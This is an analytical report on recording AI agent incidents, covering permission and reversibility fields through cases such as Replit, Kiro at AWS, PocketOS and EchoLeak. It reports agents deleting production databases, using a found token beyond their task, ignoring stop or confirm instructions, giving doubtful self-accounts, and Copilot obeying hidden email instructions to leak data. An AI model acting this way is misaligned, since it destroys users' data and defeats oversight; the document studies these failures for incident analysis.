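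These access routes are the closest thing in the proposal to a fixed set of values. It has no closed list for actions or for reversibility. One person following it could describe an event as "deleted the database" and another could describe the same event as "ran a push that removed the contacts". Nobody could measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa until someone had assigned both descriptions values from a codebook.

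### The tool's state before and after

To fill in the reversibility field, a coder needs to know the earlier state, what changed, and whether a saved copy or an undo function was available when the agent acted. Reports usually start from the state afterwards, which isn't enough to establish any of these. For example, an empty database may have lost thousands of records or never held any.

In the Replit case, a count of the records taken just before the command ran would have shown whether the database was empty, as the agent claimed. A list of the saved checkpoints would have shown on the first day that a rollback was possible, whatever the agent said.

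The paper's example of a tool's state is the contents of a shopping cart. Suppose a cart holds three items before the agent acts and none afterwards. The agent may have removed the items, and the user can put them back in a minute by checking the earlier record. Or it may have bought them, and getting the money back depends on the shop's rules. The cart is empty either way, so only the record of what happened in between, or the state of the payment account, shows which happened.

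The record therefore has to cover everything the action affected. A listing of the whole drive would have shown where Gupta's files went, while listings of the project folder before and after would have shown only that they had disappeared, which he already knew.

The proposal calls for "details about the tool's state" but doesn't specify how much detail. A complete copy of a database would serve as a backup, making a deletion reversible. Record counts, file names and the dates of saved versions take much less storage and are usually enough to fill in the field, but they can't be used to restore deleted data.

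### What goes in the report and what the company keeps

Complete logs can contain private messages, customer records and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that reports include redacted logs, and that developers and deployers keep the full versions to share with investigators on request. This is awkward for a public database, because the report describes in general terms what the tool could do, while most of the evidence about what the agent did with it stays in the company's files.

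The division works only as long as those files exist. The paper cites Anthropic's policy at the time, which was to keep inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if they broke its usage rules. It recommends a similar policy, with an extension if an investigation needs it. It would also allow longer storage from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account.

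The rules have since become more complicated. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* still gives 30 days as the limit for its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. But Anthropic's *API and data retention* says that the company does not store conversations by default, except for its most capable models. Those models have required at least 30 days of storage since June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. OpenAI keeps its API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The table gives the periods in 2026.

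| Data | Company | Standard retention |
|---|---|---|
| API conversations with most Claude models | Anthropic | None by default |
| Conversations with Claude Fable and Mythos models, from version 5 | Anthropic | At least 30 days |
| Conversations flagged for breaking usage rules | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
| Data submitted with feedback or a bug report | Anthropic | 5 years |
| Transcripts of agents that run on Anthropic's servers | Anthropic | Until the customer deletes them |
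| API logs for detecting abuse | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| Data stored by the API's agent service | OpenAI | Until the customer deletes it |

Keeping data for thirty days would have been enough for someone who investigated the Replit deletion at once, but not for an editor who returned to record 1152 a year later. Users can make it more likely that the data still exists by filing a bug report, since Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years.

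Much of the evidence about a tool's state never reaches the model's developer. Anthropic says that its command-line tool runs in the customer's environment, and that screenshots and files from its computer-use tool stay there too. To find out what was on the machine before the agent acted, an investigator would have to ask the customer.

### EchoLeak: what public information leaves open

The paper applies its framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and other Office programs. According to Goldman (2025), *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, the security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. Copilot scans the email in the background, follows the instructions, collects sensitive data from internal files, and hides where the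 instructions came from. The user doesn't have to click on anything. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and had closed the flaw by the time Aim published its findings in June.

Ezell and colleagues could identify only part of the cause in each of their three groups from public information. Copilot's scaffolding failed to filter out the malicious email or stop the data from leaving, but the scaffolding's design is secret. The instructions arrived in an inbox that Copilot could read, but the public knows little about which wordings would work. Copilot either failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, and reasoning traces might show which. To judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, investigators would also need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and a log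 of the changes.

The official vulnerability record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), contains a one-sentence description and a dash in place of the product version. It also gives two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both assessors rate the loss of confidentiality as high, but they disagree about whether an attacker could also alter data. Microsoft rates that impact as low, and the database rates it as none. That question belongs in the action field. Of the two assessors, only Microsoft had access to the system's internals.

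A more basic problem with coding EchoLeak as an incident is that the only known actions are those the researchers provoked. Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected its customers. Three days after publication, the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation, but the record doesn't give the evidence for this. "None reported" would be safer for anyone who hasn't seen Copilot's logs. Under the OECD definitions used in the paper, an event that could plausibly have led to harm is a hazard, so "hazard" seems to fit EchoLeak better than "incident".

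The case also shows a limit of before-and-after records. Copilot reads files and sends out their contents, which leaves the files unchanged. Comparing the two states would show no difference, even though the disclosure can't be undone. Microsoft's patch prevents future leaks, but it would not count as recovery from an earlier one. For disclosures, the reversibility field should record what left the system and who received it.

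Public records had the same weakness a year later. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes a similar flaw. According to its AI-generated summary, the flaw "allowed attackers" to steal emails and authentication codes, but it is unclear from this wording whether anyone did.

### Privacy, cost and missing logs

The paper acknowledges most of the objections to its proposal. To protect privacy, it proposes redacting reports and restricting access to the full logs, although it concedes that no secure system for sharing such logs exists yet. Restricted access also means the public has to trust whoever sees the evidence, so the paper suggests releasing part of the data or publishing regular summaries of trends. For coding agents, a company could partly address this by publishing only the field values. Without revealing any prompts,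 it could state that a backup existed and that the agent's login allowed deletion.

Storage costs money, which is one reason for a short default period with extensions. A harder problem is that developers gain little from sharing embarrassing findings, and unclear liability discourages them from keeping records. Ezell and colleagues look to governments for help because a regulator could demand logs from all developers. Public databases cover many companies but lack logs, and each developer has logs only for its own systems. Without rules requiring disclosure, they admit, their scheme relies on voluntary participation.

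Their weakest reply concerns customers with "zero data retention" agreements, under which the developer doesn't store prompts or responses, so a full investigation may be impossible. They answer that strict eligibility rules for these agreements could reduce misuse. That may be true, but Lemkin wasn't misusing anything, and an agent at a carefully vetted bank or hospital can also delete the wrong records.

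Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models partly closed this gap in June 2026. The trend partly reversed in August, when OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced automated monitoring that sends the company a limited warning signal while the content stays under the customer's control. The risks it mentions include an agent that continues "to act after being told to stop", much as Lemkin described. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies, but the difference has since narrowed because Anthropic now offers some customers a temporary exemption and plans to let them hold the monitoring data in their own cloud storage.

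Customer-held logs can still support an investigation if the customer retains them and agrees to share them. But the customer may have given the agent too much access, and would then have its own reasons to say little.

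## December 2025 to September 2026: cases that turned on permissions

In the shared-drive example, the agent had one login, which could delete everything. Suppose the drive had also held a text file with an administrator's password. The agent would then have had two sources of permissions: the login the worker granted, and the password, which it could reach although nobody had offered it. A coder would also want to know which one the agent used, and whether the server's records would show the worker's name or the administrator's. What the worker had authorized would be the same whichever one the agent used.

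A single permission field combines several separate facts: what access someone granted, what else the agent could reach, which access it used, and whose identity it acted under. Whether the action was authorized should be recorded separately from these. News stories usually report one or two of them as "access". The missing details mattered in two widely covered cases, an interruption at Amazon in December 2025 and the deletion of a small company's database in April 2026.

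### Kiro and the misconfigured role

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells, had caused an interruption in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it decided to delete and recreate an environment, the set of servers, programs and settings that a service runs on. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) reports that the interruption lasted about 13 hours and affected one region in mainland China. Amazon wants its own engineers to use Kiro, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* mentions a target of 80 percent weekly use.

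According to PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, the newspaper had four sources for its claims. One of them said the engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention".

Amazon replied the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It traced the problem to a misconfigured role, which on AWS is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with someone working by hand. The interruption affected one service in one of the company's 39 regions. The service, AWS Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted, and it neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

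Two smaller outlets give more detail on the permissions. Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS* reports that Kiro inherited the access of the engineer overseeing it, which a configuration mistake had made wider than intended. Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* reports that Amazon made a similar point and said Kiro by default asks for authorization before it acts. The table sorts these claims by question.

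| Question | Press account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone grant? | An engineer's access, wider than intended | A misconfigured role, with broader permissions than expected |
| What else could the agent reach? | Unknown | Unknown |
| What did the engineers authorize? | Resolving an issue without intervention | Unknown for this task; Kiro asks by default |
| What access did the agent use? | The power to delete and re-create an environment | Unknown |
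| Whose identity did it act under? | The engineer's | A role, but unknown whose |

Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts both describe access that was too wide, but they disagree about the cause. Gizmodo quotes Amazon as calling it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon says an engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have. The newspaper's account depends just as much on the wide access, because the agent could not have carried out its decision without permission to delete. A coder can therefore enter "wider than intended" without deciding whether the AI was to blame.

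Confidence in that entry should still be medium. The two accounts agree but may not be independent, because the press may have got the detail about access from Amazon. Amazon knows how it set up the role, but it also has an interest in protecting its product.

The accounts come closest to conflicting over authorization. They describe Kiro as asking before acting by default, but also as having worked without intervention. Someone may have switched the default off, in which case the engineers authorized a result and left the method to the agent. Or Kiro may have asked and an engineer approved the plan without reading it carefully, in which case the deletion was authorized, even if unwise. The summary in OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", which neither possibility clearly supports.

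According to Cord Cutters News, significant changes at Amazon normally need approval from several people, but the engineer's unusually wide access let this one through without triggering that check. If so, a coder who read only Amazon's procedures would enter "second approval required", even though this rule for staff did not limit what Kiro could do. The code freeze on Replit was likewise a rule that did not limit what the agent could do.

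The number of events is also in dispute. The OECD counts at least two outages, following the Financial Times, while Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both could be right, because according to Gizmodo's account of the Financial Times story, the earlier event did not affect any service that customers use. It would be safest to record one interruption and list the other event as an allegation.

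The AI Incident Database's description of the Kiro incident does well to give both sides of the dispute. But the record's machine-assigned values, which are the same as those on the Replit record, list AI as the main cause. Amazon says the opposite in its reply, which is one of the five reports attached to the Kiro record. Neither record has a field to show that the agent's access was too wide, which both companies conceded.

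### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Saturday 25 April 2026 its founder, Crane, described how an AI agent had deleted the company's production database the previous afternoon. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential mismatch.

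The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that the hosting company Railway provides. It needed a token to do that and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the volume's identifier and a delete command. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume. The latest copy Crane could recover himself was three months old.

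Later accounts were unclear about whose service and whose credential were involved. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor". Cursor was a separate product, and the mistake matters for coding the incident because it would suggest that Railway had built the agent and supplied its access. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes "a single unauthorized API call" and dates it to Friday 25 April, although the 25th was a Saturday. Nobody had authorized the deletion, but the token permitted it. A coder who took "unauthorized" to mean that the agent had bypassed an access control would get the permission field wrong.

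Railway's account confirms most of the founder's. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that Railway's API accepted the request as it would any other. The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane says he had created it only to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for the company's services, and did not know it could delete a volume.

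Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a narrower token. Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", able to do anything, and that customers had been asking for scoped tokens for years. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment, and says that the right scope existed but the sign-up flow didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The limits Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works, and he doesn't mention a token that could manage domains but not delete storage. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token restricted to that project might still have been able to delete its database. A token restricted to staging could not have deleted it, but it couldn't have managed the live service's domains either.

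Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that PocketOS's AI had been "granted a fully permission API token". Crane says the agent found the token, and Abdelwahab supports that account. PocketOS had granted the token to a command-line program for one job and left it where an agent working on another job could read it. The record should therefore list the staging work under what someone granted, and the token under what else the agent could reach. The access route is a found credential, the value missing from Ezell and colleagues' examples.

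The agent used PocketOS's token, so it also acted under PocketOS's identity. Abdelwahab writes that the API treated the request like one from a deployment script. Railway's records alone might not have shown that an AI agent sent it. An investigator would need Cursor's logs, or the files on Crane's machine, to connect the deletion to the agent.

Authorization is easier to establish, because both companies agree that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The evidence that someone had forbidden it is weaker. When asked why it deleted the database, the agent quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. Git is a program that keeps old versions of code, and a request to delete a storage volume is not a git command. The agent treated the rule as covering the deletion, and Crane accepted that reading. Unless the full project rules said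 more, the right entry is "not requested", with "prohibited" marked unknown.

The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This statement has the same weakness as the Replit agent's confession. If it is accurate, the agent was wrong about where it was acting. The people who authorize an agent's actions can make the same kind of mistake. In 2026 cybersecurity tests that Anthropic disclosed, models were told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems.

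A product's advertised limits aren't enough to fill in the permission field either. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop actions that would destroy production environments. He also points to a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent. In such a case, the setting shows only what the company intended the agent to be able to do, and the agent's real permission is wider.

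### How PocketOS got its data back

When Crane wrote his post, he thought the last three months of data were probably gone. He had restored the old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the missing data.

According to Leib, Crane posted on Sunday that he had been in touch with Cooper and had the data back. Abdelwahab writes that the customer was running again "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery.

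The recovery took about two days, measured from the deletion. Crane told ABC News that Cooper restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper gave the same figure, counted from when the two connected. But Crane's post says he had alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion on Friday, and it quotes a reply from him. Both figures are useful, since the 30 minutes show how fast Railway could restore the data and the two days show how long the customer waited. A field that asks only for a duration would confuse the two, so it is better to record the times of the deletion, the contact and the restoration.

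Many reports give a third figure, 30 hours. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The number seems to come from Crane's post, which he wrote 30 hours after the deletion. By then his customers were already working from the old backup, with large gaps. The OECD entry is dated 27 April, the day after the recovery Leib describes, but its summary doesn't mention the recovery.

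Reversibility is harder to code here than for Replit, because Railway had a way to restore the data that the customer could neither see nor use. Deleting a volume through Railway's website started a 48-hour waiting period in which the owner could cancel. Deleting it through the API took effect at once, and Abdelwahab writes that there was "no way to undo it". That was true for the customer, but Railway also keeps what he calls disaster backups at another site, whether or not customers have set up their own.

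Before the recovery, a careful coder could not have known that the data could be restored. In a support thread from spring 2026, *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a Railway employee told another customer that the company did "not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". Perhaps the employee meant backups that customers could request, or didn't know that the company had others. On 25 April the public evidence pointed towards "irreversible", but the correct entry was still "unknown". After the recovery it became "reversible, by the hosting company only".

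It isn't certain which backup Railway restored. Cooper mentioned both user backups and disaster backups, and Leib writes that his team restored "PocketOS' backups". Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the customer's backups "look unavailable" on the website, which could mean that they still existed. The disaster backup is the more likely source, but the entry for how the data came back should have medium confidence. The accounts don't cover what the recovery cost Railway, what the lost weekend cost PocketOS and its customers, or what happened to any bookings that customers entered into the three-month-old version before the full data returned.

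Railway then changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours, and it delayed the deletion of backups as well. Like Microsoft's patch for EchoLeak, these changes don't count as recovery.

### How much access was too much

Both Amazon and Railway conceded that the access was wider than it should have been. That judgement rests on the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. It was meant mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it fits these cases even though no attacker was involved.

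Whether access is excessive depends on which job it is measured against. The PocketOS token could delete storage, which managing domains doesn't require. The agent could also reach production, which it didn't need for its work in staging. Limiting the token to managing domains would have fixed the first problem. Keeping the token off the machine where the agent worked would have fixed the second, and would have prevented this deletion regardless of what the token allowed.

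Kiro's job is less clear. If the engineers asked it to resolve an issue and left the method open, replacing an environment might sometimes have been the right repair. The smallest set of privileges for an open-ended job is hard to define in advance, and an agent that chooses its own steps gets many such jobs. Another principle in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, separation of privilege, suits these jobs better. It requires two keys, held by different people, for an important action. Amazon's new rule requiring peer review for production access is a version of this principle.

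In each coded case, the permission field should state what the access allowed, without calling it "excessive". If the sources describe the task, a separate entry can compare that access with what the task required. A cause label such as "unchecked authority" combines the access with the comparison and adds a judgement about what went wrong.

### Misused tool or abused identity

In December 2025 the security organisation OWASP, best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a list for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) has ten categories, coded ASI01 to ASI10. Two of them, ASI02 (tool misuse) and ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse), concern permission. The list illustrates ASI03 with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope.

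ASI02 and ASI03 differ in whether the agent stayed within its privileges. Kumar and colleagues, who apply the codes in their registry of agent incidents, assign ASI02 when the agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely "while remaining within its granted privileges", and ASI03 when someone or something abuses delegation, credentials, authorization, identity or inherited privileges. In the shared-drive example, deleting the drive with the worker's login would be ASI02, while deleting it with an administrator's password from a stray file would be ASI03.

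The rule resembles the VERIS distinction between misuse and hacking. One improvement is that a coder doesn't have to guess what the agent meant to do. But the rule is less clear when applied to the three cases.

| Case | Reason for ASI02 | Reason for ASI03 |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent used the database access that the platform had given it | Weak, since it used no borrowed or found credential |
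| Kiro | The role allowed the deletion | The agent reportedly inherited an engineer's access, wider than intended |
| PocketOS | The token allowed the deletion | The agent took a token that its owner had created for another job |

PocketOS looks like the easiest of the three cases to code, and ASI03 is the better code, but published accounts classify it differently. Wise, in *When AI Agents Turn Destructive*, uses it as an example of ASI02, in which an agent uses "a legitimate, authorized tool the wrong way" and needs no stolen credentials. ITPro presents it as a warning about identity security. The disagreement comes from the word "granted" in the rule. Railway had granted the token the power to delete volumes, but PocketOS had not granted the token to the agent. A coder who looks at the token therefore finds that the request stayed within the token's privileges, while one who looks at the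 agent finds that it exceeded its own. The rule would work better if it specified the privileges granted to the agent for its task.

That change would not settle which code fits the Kiro case. If the agent inherited the engineer's access, Amazon's setup granted it, though nobody intended the access to be so wide. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* lists "un-scoped privilege inheritance" as a typical ASI03 pattern, in which a powerful agent passes its full access to one with a narrow job. An engineer passing excessive access to Kiro would be similar. But *OWASP ASI02*, by Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues, lists over-privileged access as an ASI02 pattern, so excessive access can fit either code. "Abuse" is also an odd word for an agent using the only access it has. ASI02 seems the better first choice for Kiro, with ASI03 added if a stronger source confirms the inheritance. Both codes depend on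 the press account that Kiro deleted the environment, which Amazon has not confirmed.

The Replit deletion is hard to classify because it happened during a code freeze. Lemkin had withdrawn the agent's authorization but left its database access in place. The agent used that ordinary access, which points to ASI02. But Bhavsar and colleagues describe ASI02 as covering an agent acting "within its authorized privileges", which might exclude the deletion. Kumar and colleagues write "granted" rather than "authorized", so their wording covers it. Sotiropoulos and colleagues instead list Replit under ASI10, the category for rogue agents, which they associate with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The evidence for concealment is poor, so ASI02 is the safer category for the deletion itself. ASI10 can still apply under Kumar and colleagues' definition, which includes harmful behaviour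 outside an agent's authorized scope.

Kumar and colleagues allow several codes on one record, so coders don't have to force a doubtful case into one category. Their 451 records within OWASP's scope carry 2.14 codes on average. But Kiro and PocketOS could then both receive ASI02 and ASI03, although the Kiro agent reportedly used access that came with the job and the PocketOS agent reportedly went looking for a credential. Only the order of the codes would show this difference, because the first code on each record counts as the main one. Separate entries for what someone granted, what the agent could reach and what it used would preserve the difference, and a researcher could still derive the OWASP codes from these entries under either reading of "granted".

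## February to September 2026: cases that turned on whether the action could be undone

Whether the PocketOS deletion could be undone depended on who was trying to undo it, the customer or the hosting company. Other cases from 2026 were just as hard to classify as reversible or not, and coding them requires a clearer definition of "reversible."

### Getting back to the earlier state

An exact definition comes from research on side effects, the damage an AI agent does along the way while carrying out a task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted to train agents that would, for example, cross a room without breaking a vase. In their approach, an action is reversible to the degree that the agent can still reach the earlier state. The reachability of a state y from a state x is

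R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here x is the state after the action and y is the earlier state. π is a policy, a rule for choosing what to do next, and N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. The discount factor γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, makes slower returns to y count for less. E is the average over chance outcomes. R is the discounted chance of getting back to y if the agent follows the best policy.

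Suppose each step lasts an hour and γ is 0.99. If the best policy restores a database in one hour, R is 0.99. If restoring it takes 24 hours, R is about 0.79, and if that attempt has only an even chance of working, R is about 0.39. If the database cannot be restored, R is 0. If γ is 1, delay has no effect, and R is the best available probability of ever restoring the database.

Krakovna and colleagues show that this measure isn't enough by itself. A penalty of 1 − R reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages how much harder every possible state has become to reach:

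d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states s, c is the current state, and b is a baseline to compare it with. In one of the simulated worlds, an agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing it into a corner puts more states out of reach than pushing it to the side, so it gets a larger penalty. Nobody can list every possible state of a company's database, so a coder can't calculate d for a real incident. But the objection to 1 − R also applies to incident records, because a field that records only whether an action was irreversible doesn't show how much was lost.

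Comparing the outcome with the starting state would blame the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, so Krakovna and colleagues prefer as a baseline the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step. A coder can likewise compare a restored backup with what the database would have held by then without the deletion, including whatever people entered after the backup was made.

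The formula misses some things that matter in real incidents. It assumes that the agent restores the state, but after most incidents a person or a company does, and different people and companies can undo different things. The result also depends on what counts as part of the state. If an agent publishes a confidential file and the owner takes it down an hour later, the files are back as they were, but the people who read it still know what it said. If the state included people's memories, almost every disclosure would be irreversible. That would be accurate, but a coder would have to give the same value to a file that ten people read and one that ten thousand read.

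### DataTalks.Club: a copy the owner couldn't see

On the evening of 26 February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's AWS cloud. The fullest account is his own, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. He used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a list of them in a "state file". The agent had advised him to keep the new site separate from DataTalks.Club, his online course platform, but he had put both in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

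Grigorev's state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the running systems and started building them a second time. Grigorev cancelled this and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then said it would run "terraform destroy", which removes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this was logical and didn't stop it.

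At about 11 pm the command deleted the production database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the network and servers around it. The automated snapshots (saved copies of the database) were also lost. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but a coder who considered nothing else would miss that the agent had swapped the state files and so pointed the command at the live platform.

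Around midnight Grigorev paid for a faster level of AWS support. By about 12:30 AWS had confirmed that it still held a snapshot, although his console showed none. Its engineers restored the snapshot at about 10 pm on Friday, and he rebuilt the database from it. He had already started rebuilding the other systems himself. One table in the rebuilt database contained 1,943,200 rows, and all the homework assignments were visible.

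Grigorev plausibly recovered all the data, but the row count doesn't prove it because he gives no count from before the deletion. AWS made a snapshot every night at 2 am. If it restored the one from that morning, up to 21 hours of student submissions could be missing. The recovery took about a day. The support upgrade added about 10 percent to his cloud costs, and he was still paying the increase when he wrote the post, so a single sum would be misleading. He doesn't put a price on his own time or on the day the students lost.

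Grigorev writes that he was already planning how to continue the current course without the data, but that the loss would have been permanent for older courses. So the same deletion could have done much more lasting damage to some parts of the database than to others.

### Lobstar Wilde: one transfer, two prices

Lobstar Wilde is a cryptocurrency-trading AI agent built by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. According to ForkLog, Pash gave it a wallet holding $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL on 20 February 2026 and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers then created a joke currency named after the agent and directed the fees to its wallet. Soon afterwards, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL, supposedly to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him all of its joke currency, about 5 percent of the total supply.

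Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about 52,439,000. It values the tokens sent at roughly $250,000. HodlFM puts their market value at the time of the transfer at about $441,788, and OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives $441,000.

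Both figures could be right, because the price moved quickly. HodlFM reports that the total value of the currency fell to around $600,000 after the transfer and then rebounded to more than $8 million. Five percent would have been worth about $30,000 at the low and about $400,000 after the rebound. The number of tokens is the better value to record, along with each dollar figure and when and how it was calculated.

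The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 for the tokens, because there were few buyers. Pash's agent would have had the same trouble selling them, so it probably couldn't have sold them for $441,000.

The OECD summary calls blockchain transactions irreversible, which is true only in the sense that the sender can't cancel one and there is no bank in between to cancel it for him. The recipient could have sent the tokens back, at least until he sold them. Pash could also have bought replacements, since the tokens are interchangeable. A coder should enter that the sender had no means of undoing the payment, that the recipient could have returned the tokens, and that there is no report of a return.

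### OpenClaw: emails in the trash

On 23 February Summer Yue, director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), posted that an AI agent called OpenClaw was "speedrun deleting" her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to a Mac mini desktop computer to do so.

In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suggests that the inbox was too large for the agent. When a session exceeds the amount of text a language model can work with at one time, the agent compresses the earlier part, which is called context compaction. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, writes that Yue's safety instructions disappeared during compaction.

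Reports differ on what happened to the emails. Çıtak says more than 200 were deleted. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives the number as "hundreds" and mentions data loss. The incident list on AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that the agent "Tried to Delete" them, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* refers to a "near-miss".

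A detail in her screenshot may explain the disagreement. According to Willison (2026), the agent's Gmail commands included a note to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", apart from the emails on a keep list. Users can restore a deleted message from the trash themselves for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. After that they can't, though the administrator of an organisation's accounts has other options.

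If OpenClaw's command moved the emails to the trash, as the note suggests, Yue could have restored them until late March. The action is then best described as moving more than 200 emails to the trash, which one reporter could call deleting and another could call trying to delete. None of these reports mentions whether she restored them. The entry for whether they could be restored is "probably yes", and the entry for how much was restored is "unknown". "Data loss" would be correct only if she didn't restore them all before the deadline or some of them never reached the trash.

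### Claude Opus 5: recovered or rebuilt

In late July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems without asking. Antipov (2026) recounts the incident from the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The agent was using Prisma, a tool that manages database structure. To plan a change, Prisma replays all earlier changes in a disposable "shadow" database. The agent entered the live database's address in the field for the disposable one.

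In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on Prisma's own blog, Madden (2026) explains that Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. In this case, the wipe affected all 22 tables. Antipov lists the wiped data: nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison settings, user accounts, reviews and likes. Prisma then started rebuilding the structure from outdated files that did not include the tables for blog posts and access keys, so those two tables disappeared completely.

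Backups saved part of the content, and the developer pieced together more from other sources. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that "most content was later recovered or rebuilt". Coders should separate recovered content from rebuilt content, because a developer can write an equally good new description of a software tool, but only the reviewer can rewrite a review. Antipov lists reviews among the losses without saying whether they were restored. The share of the content that came from backups is unknown, as are the time and cost of the restoration.

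Prisma's newest version no longer uses a shadow database, and it labels every planned database change as additive, widening, data or destructive. A coder could fill in the action field by copying such a label instead of interpreting a command. The labels don't show whether a change can be undone, since a destructive change is reversible if the database has a fresh backup. Madden also announces a service that will make a backup immediately before it changes a database, so a deletion made through it would be reversible but still labelled "destructive".

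### Separate fields for undoing

There is no agreed standard for recording how much of an agent's action could be undone, or how much was. The six fields in the table are one way to divide that information, based on these cases.

| Field | DataTalks.Club | Lobstar Wilde | OpenClaw emails | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a means of undoing exist? | Yes, a snapshot | Not for the sender; the recipient could return the tokens | Probably, the Gmail trash | Yes, for part of the data |
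| Did anyone use it? | Yes | None reported | Unknown | Yes |
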